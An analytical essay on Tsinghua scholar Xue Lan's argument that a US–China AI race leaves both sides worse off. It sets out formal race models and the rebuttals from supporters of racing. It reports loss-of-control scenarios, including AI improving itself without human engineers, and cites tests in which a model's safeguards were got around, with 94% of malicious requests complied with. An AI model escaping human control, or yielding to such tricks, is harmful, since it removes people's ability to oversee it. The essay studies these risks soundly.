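# Xue Lan's argument that a US–China AI race is lose-lose

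## Who Xue Lan is and what he argues

Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and politicians in Washington commonly describe AI development as a race between the two countries that one of them will win. This race framing has support in both American parties. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders departed from it in April 2026 when he called for collaboration with China. Asked in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, President Donald Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Babic (2026), in *各国须跳出将AI视为一场竞赛的思维,打破零和博弈僵局*, a commentary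 against the framing, explained that it assumes a contest in which the winner gains a lot at the loser's expense. Such a contest is usually called zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the other's loss.

Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, rejects the framing of AI as a US–China race, which he thinks misdescribes how AI is developing. He also thinks that the dangers of AI reach both countries whoever is ahead, and that the two should work together on safety while they continue to compete in other areas. "Lose-lose" is a summary of his position, not a quotation, and means that both sides end up worse off than under an alternative they could have had. Xue is not known to have used the term in any published remark, or the Chinese words 双输 ("both lose") or 零和 ("zero-sum").

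### Training and official ties

Xue trained as an engineer before he turned to policy. He earned a first degree at an optics institute in Changchun, two master's degrees at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, according to his profile at Brookings, the Washington think tank where he is a nonresident senior fellow. The doctorate was in engineering and public policy. He taught at George Washington University and returned to China in 1996, according to SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), a conference biography from Singapore. From 2000 to 2018 he helped run and then ran Tsinghua's school of public policy. He is now dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international master's programme, and heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance.

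Xue has close ties to the Chinese state. He is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the University of Hong Kong's biography of him for a 2026 conference. He chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which drew up the principles that preceded China's AI rules. He is also one of the leaders of CnAISDA, the association that has served as China's AI safety institute since June 2025, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a 2026 memo from MIRI, an American research group that works on the dangers of superhuman AI. At the United Nations, he sits on a committee of public administration experts and on the leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum.

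Xue advises one of the two governments he wants to bring together, which is a reason to weigh his words with that in mind. He does not simply repeat official plans, though. At a panel in Beijing in March 2024, an audience member asked whether China could pool its computing resources for big AI breakthroughs. Xue thought this might have worked under the planned economy of a few decades ago but would be very difficult today. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise (2024) noted in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* that a government agency was working on exactly such a network at the time. Xue's worry about extreme risks also predates the current talks between the two governments. In March 2024 he also attended a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing that drafted a statement on red lines for AI.

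Xue is best known in policy studies for "agile governance", a concept he helped bring into Chinese policymaking. It addresses what scholars call the pacing problem, the lag of rules behind technology. In *Agile Governance*, Xue explained to the podcast host Kuo that by the time a regulator has reviewed the evidence, consulted everyone and published a thorough rule, the technology it meant to regulate has changed. He wants regulators to act fast, accept gaps and patch them later, and to stop playing cat and mouse with companies, while keeping heavy penalties for clear dangers to the public. He came to the US–China question from this work on how governments can keep up with AI.

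### What he told the Sanders panel

Sanders held his panel on the existential threat of AI at the Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026 (the morning of 30 April in Beijing). Xue and Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video from Beijing. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal also took part. The newsletter Pekingnology published a transcript under the title *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

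Sanders first asked Xue whether the world had come together against the threat from AI as it had against nuclear war and pandemics. Xue said it had not done so enough, or very effectively. He described the AI summits, United Nations bodies and many regional and bilateral initiatives as fragmented, and gave three reasons. The risks are uncertain, so people cannot foresee all of them. The technology moves much faster than governance. Geopolitics makes it very hard for the major AI countries to design guardrails together. Only the third reason involves rivalry, so the other two obstacles would remain even if the United States and China became friends.

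Later he turned to what should change. His answer ran to a few paragraphs and contained three claims that are worth separating:

- The story of a two-country race is an "inaccurate narrative". Many leading companies are American or Chinese at the moment, but disruptive innovation has overturned other industries and could do so here. The real race is a global one to build models that are safe, reliable and useful.
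- Danger does not respect borders. In his words, "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".
- Safety is a zone of mutual interest, and the two countries can work on it in spite of the geopolitical rivalry.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Someone who wants the United States to win might agree that the dangers of AI cross borders and conclude that America should develop advanced AI first. Someone else might think the race is real and still favour a safety agreement, like the arms agreements the superpowers made during the Cold War.

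There are two published versions of the exchange, and the differences matter a little. Xue's institute, I-AIIG, published the tidier one, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In it, Sanders quotes an earlier lecture in which Xue called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room", and asks him to talk about it. In the newsletter's transcript, the same answer follows a question about the lessons of history, and the phrase does not appear at that point. The institute may have worked from prepared questions. Its text also makes the point about disruption more concrete by suggesting that the leading companies and models might come from other countries years from now. In both versions Xue keeps the word "race", but objects to who the competitors are and to a goal that leaves out safety.

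### Is the narrative inaccurate?

Xue's stated reason is that new entrants may disrupt the AI industry, as they have disrupted others. On the panel he named no such industry and no likely entrant, and his later statements make the forecast look weaker. In an interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, he said that large models have a high barrier to entry and that perhaps only China and the United States now have the resources to develop them (translated in Pekingnology, 2026). In October he went further, writing in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, an essay on the state of global AI governance, that the two are the only AI powers with the full technology stack (Xue, 2026).

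This isn't a flat contradiction, since on the panel he was also speaking about what might change. But it means the race framing still fairly describes the frontier today. The possibility that a third country will one day catch up is little help to a government that has to decide about chips and safety rules this year.

There are better grounds for calling the narrative inaccurate. One is that the two countries may have different goals. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says that American AI grows out of private investment and leads in software and in large models that act as agents, while Chinese AI follows state planning and leads in robots and other physical uses. It concludes that the race framework oversimplifies both countries' aims. Babic also argues that "AI race" is the wrong term, because a duel presupposes a prize that the two sides cannot share. Xue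 made a related observation in the People's Daily interview, though he was talking about who should profit from AI. He said that oil is gone once somebody burns it, whereas everyone can use the same data at the same time. He is right about data, but this is much less true of advanced chips and electricity, where one buyer's purchases can easily leave another short.

Xue readily talks about competition when he addresses a Chinese audience. In a speech at a Tsinghua conference, which the university's Institute for Service Economy and Digital Governance published on 30 July 2026, he argued that AI has entered its "second half", in which applying the technology matters as much as improving it. He compared today's language models to the engines of the first cars. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, the car was a toy for the rich. It changed society only once there were roads,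 filling stations, loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights, and it remade American suburbs and the geopolitics of oil only after the Second World War. Xue said AI likewise needs computing infrastructure, rules for data, organisations able to change, and public trust.

Xue drew a partly strategic conclusion from this. He said that those who put the four together will gain "a genuine advantage in this long-term competition", in the translation he revised for Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). He called the task a strategic foundation for China's move from follower to shaper of global technology, and said the Chinese public's favourable attitude to AI was one of the conditions that help.

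One can reconcile this with what Xue said on the panel. The competition he describes in the speech is slower than a race and has no obvious finishing line. It is more like the competition between industrial economies, and two countries could both do well at it. But the speech also shows that he thinks relative position matters. He expects lasting advantages to go to whoever organises best, and he would like China to have them.

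### The danger that both countries share

On the panel Xue said little about what the shared danger is, but in the People's Daily interview he sorted AI risks into three kinds: malicious use or misuse; loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system; and systemic risk, AI's effect on the different parts of society. He called loss of control "the most concerning". He thought misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear, while systemic effects were only just starting to, because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

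When an interviewer asked whether a pause in AI development could work, Xue did not say yes or no. He singled out one path to loss of control, in which AI continuously improves itself with no further involvement from human engineers. There would then be no way of knowing how capable it might become, and he said that stage "must be avoided". In August he returned to the subject in a conversation on Chinese television, which Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026) summarised. He said that people know exactly what the consequences of nuclear weapons are, while a great deal about AI is unknown, and that if a self-improving system crosses some critical line, the danger becomes uncontrollable.

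The claim that nobody is safe unless everybody is fits loss of control best. There is no reason to expect a system that nobody can stop to stay in one country, and it would matter little to the neighbours whose data centre it came from. The claim also fits misuse fairly well. In October Xue pointed to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find software vulnerabilities on a large scale by itself, and software with the same vulnerabilities runs in both China and the US. He called the shortage of shared safety tools for dealing with such models a question of survival. The claim is weakest for systemic effects. If AI puts office workers in Ohio out of work, or Chinese students rely on a chatbot for all their thinking, the harm may spread through trade or politics, but most of it stays in the country where it starts, and that country's government can deal with it alone.

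Misuse also raises a question about Xue's support for open source. Anyone, including a criminal, can run an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public. When this worry came up on the Beijing panel in 2024, Xue replied that people who intend evil will always find a way, and that what matters is a system to prevent and stop abuse. His October essay again recommends spreading Chinese open-source models to help poorer countries. But Xue has also told an American audience that one country's lack of safety is everyone's lack of safety, as a reason to cooperate. By that principle, a country's decision to publish a dangerous model concerns every other country. This would give Americans a reason to object to Chinese releases, which Xue does not discuss.

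### Safety apart from the rivalry

To argue that rivals can cooperate on safety, Xue likes to cite competitors that share basic research. In the August conversation, he said that Samsung, Intel and other competing chipmakers did basic research together in the 1990s and then went back to competing on products. He had suggested something similar for AI in 2024, with rivals sharing basic research and competing on what they build from it.

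The example shows that competitors can set aside some work to do together, but not that rival states can, and the two cases differ in ways that weaken Xue's argument. The chipmakers wanted the same commercial result, could each use it at once, and did not suspect each other of preparing for war. Governments that share findings about dangerous capabilities may reveal how capable their own models are.

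His October essay contains much evidence that AI safety work is not currently separate from rivalry between countries. Safety research institutes are divided by political camp. Each country tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) by its own methods, and because countries don't recognise each other's results, one country's findings cannot be checked under another's system. Technology controls and limits on exchange have disrupted joint work among scientists. If this is right, separating safety from rivalry is a goal Xue hopes to achieve, and his specific proposals are attempts to do so.

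Xue blames the "technology-leading countries", which he says see victory in the AI competition as essential to their technological hegemony and their so-called national security. He says they cut regulation and expand investment at home, while abroad they use export controls (limits on selling technology such as advanced chips), financial decoupling, and exports of the "full stack" of AI to lock other countries in. He argues that they use the language of governance to disguise a technological blockade, and he denies that this is an honest disagreement about governance. He does not name the United States in that passage, but the policies he lists are American ones.

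He had been only slightly more diplomatic in the July interview. When the conversation turned to whether other countries had made commitments on AI comparable to China's, he declined to comment further on the United States, then added that there was "little reason to expect more from it in this area at present". In his view, that made China's leadership all the more important. He also praised President Xi Jinping's vision and foresight, and the Communist Party's ability to learn.

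Some of this is the tone that the setting calls for. A State Council counsellor who gives an interview to the Party's newspaper will praise the Party, and Xue was more conciliatory in front of a senator. The October essay has a conciliatory side as well. It says that competition between the great powers is intensifying and that channels for dialogue are opening too, and it treats the coming US–China talks as an important chance. (Although the essay appeared on 8 October, Xue wrote of the two presidents' next meeting as still ahead, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, places Xi's arrival in the United States on 23 September.)

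Another passage is harder to dismiss as a matter of tone. Xue writes that China has offered the world safety governance just when the supply from others was shrinking, and he describes this as a choice of "strategic timing" that explains why China's plan has won wide recognition. Here he describes safety as a field in which a country can gain on its rivals. He accuses the technology leaders of making governance part of the competition, but he does some of that himself in this passage. An American official who read both passages could fairly ask whether cooperation on safety is meant to be separate from the competition or a way to do well in it. It may be both, and that need not rule out cooperation, since states often cooperate for the sake of their reputation. But neither side can assume that the two are separate.

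### Can there be no race and also a harmful one?

Taken literally, Xue's position is inconsistent, because a race cannot be making the United States and China less safe if they are not in one.

On the panel, Xue called the *narrative* of a race inaccurate, but a false narrative can still do real damage. Depositors who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by all withdrawing their money at once. Similarly, two governments that wrongly believe they are in a race may drop safety rules they see as a handicap and cut off contact between scientists that they see as a leak. They then never build the safeguards that require both of them. *Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao Qian, vice dean of Xue's institute, makes the first step of this argument explicit: the language of a race reshapes how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand the relationship.

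Xue never quite argues that the race is lose-lose, but his claims together imply it. He told Sanders that geopolitics blocks joint guardrails, and he wrote in October that the wish to win drives deregulation and export controls. He also argues that the worst risks fall on everyone. The warning that continued competition could lead humanity to lose control of AI came from Sanders that evening, not from Xue, as Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported.

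If the race is only a mistaken story, as this reading has it, a better story should do much to end it. But Xue also holds that only two countries have the full stack and that lasting advantages can be won. Those are reasons to hurry even for a government that isn't confused about anything. Describing the true race as one among companies worldwide doesn't help much, because companies cut corners too, and adding competitors from other countries does not obviously make anyone more careful. Xue includes safety in his description of the winning model, but he gives no reason why customers or governments would reward the safest developer over the fastest.

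His case would probably be stronger if he didn't deny that there is a race. He could grant that the race is real and that each side has sensible reasons to run it, and still argue that both may end up worse off than if they had agreed to slow down or share safety work. Other Chinese commentators already argue along these lines. The experts in Chen's article say that declaring a winner would not remove the shared risks. Whether a real race is lose-lose then depends on how much safety each side gives up to go faster and how bad it is to come second, and Xue has not estimated either.

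## What models of technology races say about safety

Xue offers no formal model of a race, but several existing models show when his conclusion would follow. Whether it does depends mostly on how far ahead the leader is, how much each side minds losing, and how bad a disaster would be.

### Two developers and one winner

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

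A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to a rival, while a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Here e is enmity, the share of a safe outcome's value that a team loses when its rival wins. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the front-runner be ahead by Δ. If the front-runner picks safety s, the rival can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The front-runner is secure only if the rival has no reason to overtake:

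s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The front-runner wants as much safety as it can afford, so it picks s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. (Armstrong and colleagues argue for this result in words, and the inequality spells out their reasoning.)

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the safety level s is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The race is then worth 0.4 to the front-runner and 0.2 to the rival. Both would have done better if both had been fully safe, because the front-runner would still have won and the outcome would have been worth 1 to the front-runner and 0.5 to the rival.

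The front-runner can't fix this by being more careful on its own. If it raised its safety to 0.5, the rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. Promises alone wouldn't hold either. If both sides promised full safety, the rival could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and do better than the 0.5 it would get by keeping its promise.

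In this model, a race is lose-lose when the lead is smaller than the enmity and the enmity is below 1. If the lead is larger, neither side gives up any safety. If enmity is 1, the rival gets nothing whether the front-runner succeeds or causes a disaster, so the race doesn't make the rival worse off. The front-runner still loses badly, since with a lead of 0.2 its safety falls to 0.2. Xue's conclusion therefore holds only if the side that is behind finds the other's safe victory at least somewhat tolerable.

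People who want a bigger American lead and people who want better relations can both cite this formula. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises s to 0.8, and so does halving enmity to 0.25. But a single policy may change both. If a measure to hold the rival back raises the lead to 0.3 but also raises enmity to 0.75, s stays at 0.4, and the rival is worse off than before. A policy that widens the lead makes the race safer only if it raises enmity by a smaller proportion. Nobody has measured enmity for any government, so it's hard to say which real policies meet this condition.

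The formula leaves out a danger of large leads, because a rival in the model can only cut its own safety and cannot attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list war alongside loss of control and the risk of being overtaken. They argue that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger, and that a state that expects to fall behind for good may be tempted to strike early. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a very advanced AI, but they reply that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. If they are right, the risk of war may grow with the lead while the pressure to skimp on safety shrinks.

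### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities mostly raises the risk of disaster, though they had expected it to help. They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. The risk in the first is never higher than in the other two. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give a disaster risk of 50% when teams know no capabilities, 78% when each knows only its own, and 67% when all know every capability. With enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the figures are 0%, 33% and 42%, so full openness is the most dangerous. Information can raise the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners.

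Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but that discovering a narrow gap makes the race more dangerous.

These results seem to weaken the case for what Xue wants, which is for the two countries to share more about their models, but they come from races in which each side chooses only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the best AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. The paper considers two simple strategies, racing and pacing. In pacing, the leader goes a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches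 up. Of the two, only racing can last if the hazard is low, and only pacing can last if it is high. In between, either can happen.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes pacing harder to keep up. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, one that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Two governments that watch each other for years seem closer to this model than to a race in which each side chooses only once. Xue's case for shared testing still holds, but a test that reveals a narrow gap between the two sides could do harm unless they also have some agreement for it to support.

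### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think an agreement is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both kept it. The stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's, is a more hopeful model. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who is sure the others will stay has no reason to leave.

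The same AI race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries developing AI that can replace human thinking at most or all important tasks. Each country keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B, but if either accelerates, the danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. If x is the chance that a country at the baseline beats one that accelerates, accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) before c is subtracted. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, and in a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if it is less.

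To illustrate the difference, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that accelerating alone is worth an extra 2.

| What the countries do | Danger costs each country 1 | Danger costs each country 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

In both columns, both countries are worse off if both accelerate than if neither does. A race can therefore be lose-lose in either game, as Xue concludes, but his remedy depends on which game it is. When the danger reduces payoffs by 1, each country is tempted to cheat on an agreement (7 is better than 6). When it reduces them by 3, neither wants to cheat if it trusts the other (6 is better than 5), but a country that expects the other to cheat will still accelerate (3 is better than 1). Abraham and colleagues therefore put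 a lot of weight on verification, meaning ways for each side to check what the other is doing.

They also let the countries choose repeatedly until one succeeds. Cooperation can then survive even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each country can punish the other for cheating by accelerating later. But this works best when the breakthrough is probably still far off and steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time and concludes that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

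Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, say the United States and China are in something closer to a stag hunt than to the car race in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two drivers head for a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Their reason is again that the two sides can share the prize. Both sides can share the use of a model, but that doesn't show that there is little to gain from building one first. In RAND's terms, Babic and Wong would need to show that A − B is small or that c is large, and they estimate neither.

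Katzke and Futerman (2024) do better here, because they argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a large prize brings a large danger. People who want to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) believe that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed. If so, they argue, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished, or to steal the results. A system able to defeat the great powers' armies would also be deadly to its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democracy.

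In one model, the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In an example, restraint by both states is worth 10 to each, and racing by both is worth 1 to each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect.

The weak point is the payoff of 2 for winning alone. A government that valued winning alone at 12 would again face a prisoner's dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument also covers only a race to superintelligence. They acknowledge that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

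### How bad does the danger have to be?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that disaster is no worse than total defeat, which seems too mild if disaster could mean human extinction. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, drops that assumption. In its model, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a pause by both sides is stable once the chance that a newly built superintelligence causes a catastrophe passes 10%. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%.

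Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extended the Armstrong model in the same direction. They assume that a winner who raced has a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race where small advantages count for a lot, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if catastrophe were about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, a state's choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the states are not evenly matched, a worried front-runner may pause while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to win.

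Others doubt that a greater danger would slow anyone down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that if a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, whoever causes it, a country suffers the same harm whether it deploys first or second. The harm therefore doesn't affect the decision about when to deploy. In Tan's model, a bigger catastrophe only widens the range of conditions under which countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

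Tan explains that the RAND study describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while his own model describes a race already under way, in which each country assumes that the other is accelerating. Neither believes that its own restraint would make the world safer, so the danger of racing doesn't affect its choice. Which model applies therefore depends largely on whether both countries are already committed to racing. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, there is still time for the kind of agreement that Abraham and colleagues describe. One of Tan's remedies, sharing the winner's gains, would also work in the Armstrong model, since a loser who receives a share has less reason for enmity.

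### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a single winner, whereas Xue expects newcomers and a long competition. If the runner-up can catch up later, coming first is worth less, which makes cooperation easier. But adding competitors raises the risk of disaster in the Armstrong model, from 67% with two teams to 83% with five, when capabilities are public and spread between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5. The global race among many companies that Xue describes could therefore be more dangerous than the two-country race he rejects.

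The Armstrong model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If joint research halved that loss for both sides, the rival would have to cut its safety twice as far to overtake, and s in the first example would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Doubling the lead would have the same effect, but joint research doesn't require either side to fall behind or become less hostile. This is a better argument for shared safety research than Xue's argument from the history of chipmakers, though it works only if the research reduces the capability lost to safety and does not just speed up both sides.

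The models also simplify by treating each country as a single actor. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies. Roussel and colleagues concede that real policy results from many smaller contests, and that an American president's party faces a presidential election every four years. Leaders may reject an agreement that would be good for their country, or sign one that their companies then evade.

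The simpler models also assume that both sides know how large the danger is. Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University argues in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism") that this assumption matters a great deal. He expects states to cooperate on risks that are high and easy to identify, even without much trust, and to race where risks are high and hard to identify. Loss of control looks hard to identify at present. If so, testing methods that both governments accept could give each a reason to make a promise, as well as a way to check whether the other side is keeping its own.

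## What supporters of racing reply

Several of Xue's American critics objected to him before he had spoken. In a post that Responsible Statecraft dated to before the panel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He added that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, respected Sanders's worries about AI but thought them overstated. Fox News quoted him as not wanting Americans to "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party in those discussions". On 27 April, two days before the panel, the Republican congressman Pat Harrigan pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus. He asked, in effect, why a country that shuts out American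 companies should be included in the discussion.

The Washington Post later published an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Pekingnology quotes it as saying that Xue and Zeng "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". The transcript doesn't support this. Xue mentioned UN bodies only as examples of fragmented efforts, and Zeng said he had once briefed the Security Council. One could infer that Xue would like the UN to do better, but he proposed that American, Chinese and other scientists develop safety standards and protocols together.

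Much of the other criticism was about Sanders. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to ban new AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules. Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser in Trump's first term, attacked the panel and the bill together in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026). Xue said nothing about data centres on the panel. Still, the general arguments for an American lead would challenge his view even if nobody had aimed them at him.

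### Who sets the standard

Bessent argues that the American lead in AI gives Washington leverage. On 14 May, while the two governments were discussing AI at their summit in Beijing, he told CNBC that Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails because the United States was ahead. He thought there would be no discussions if China were ahead. He planned to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI models and then spread them to the world, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

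Safety rules tend to follow power, as the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues, so a country that gives up its lead also gives up much of its influence over how others use AI. Supporters also have reason to care which country's safety practices spread. Anthropic found that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published safety evaluations. The Decoder reported that a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when American government testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards. In the Armstrong model, a long enough lead can also improve safety.

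Bessent's account doesn't fully explain why Beijing talks, though. The United States was also ahead during the two years when official talks on AI safety had stopped, so a US lead isn't enough to get Beijing to talk. Being ahead doesn't make a country unwilling to talk either, since the United States was talking while it was ahead.

The agenda in Beijing suggests that China had another motive for talking. The two sides were planning a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, soon after Mythos had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. Such misuse is the kind of shared danger Xue has in mind, and China would have reason to discuss it whether it was ahead or behind. Bessent could fairly reply that Mythos was American, and that Beijing had more to fear because it had no model as good.

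Xue answers that the two countries should write standards together. He could have added that American standards protect people from a Chinese model only if its developers adopt them, and those developers are more likely to adopt standards that Chinese scientists helped write.

The two governments don't mean the same thing by "safety". When Sanders asked about children and social media, Xue brought up Chinese rules to keep online information safe for children and society, and newer ones to ensure that it is accurate and true. Many Americans would call some of those rules censorship. Joint standards would probably have to leave them out and keep to narrower questions, such as whether people can shut a model down or whether it will help someone make a weapon. Xue's talk of technology and protocols suggests a similar focus, but he didn't say what joint standards should leave out.

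### Whether it matters who wins

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have made one of the fullest cases for an American lead in AI. *2028* (2026), a policy paper the company published during the Beijing summit, says that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power among nations. It describes two futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months, and democracies shape the norms for AI. In the other, Chinese labs nearly catch up, Beijing expands surveillance and repression, and Huawei's data centres win customers abroad. Amodei had also warned earlier that year, in a long essay called "The Adolescence of Technology", that AI could help governments commit terrible crimes.

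The White House adviser David Sacks puts the same fear more bluntly. He says the biggest risk of AI is George Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*, and that if America loses its lead, other countries will build on Chinese models that censor and rewrite history, as Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, reported. (Sacks has not always sounded so relaxed about the Terminator. At the panel, Sanders read out a deleted post in which Sacks called artificial general intelligence "a potential successor species".)

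Xue has no good answer to this. The closest he came on the panel was to propose that the two countries help poorer ones build up their own AI, because a world where only a few countries and companies have the most powerful tool would be "frightening". He was objecting to concentrated power whoever holds it, which doesn't answer the point that people might reasonably prefer one holder to another.

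Others have tried to answer the case for racing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no finish line at which one side becomes all-powerful, and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that Amodei's date for transformative AI has moved from 2026–2027 to 2028. This last objection is weak, because a forecast that slips by a year may still be right, and AI has advanced so quickly since the summer of 2026 that Amodei now cites its speed as a reason to slow down.

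Bauschard's question is harder to answer, but it applies differently to the two dangers Anthropic describes. A government can watch its own citizens with second-best models, so an American lead would not protect people in China from surveillance, though it might limit how much of the technology Beijing can export. Who is ahead does matter for the balance of power, to China as well as to the United States. In cyber warfare, even a few months' lead might make a big difference, because a state that finds software weaknesses first can use them before others repair them.

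In the Armstrong model, believing that the rival's victory would be intolerable counts as high enmity, which makes a close race more dangerous. Anthropic's solution is to make sure the race isn't close. That requires a large and lasting lead. Asia Society puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at just two or three months, though Bessent, in a clip that Brookings played on its podcast, said that China was "trailing substantially".

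### What Amodei wants now

Amodei has repeatedly called for a slowdown since June, though that does not make him a convert to Xue's side. According to ThePrint's *AI is now building itself, getting out of Human control* (2026), he said that month that all the relevant AI developers in the world, friendly or not, must agree to slow down or pause. Fortune (2026) reported that he signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. In September, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for AI laws.

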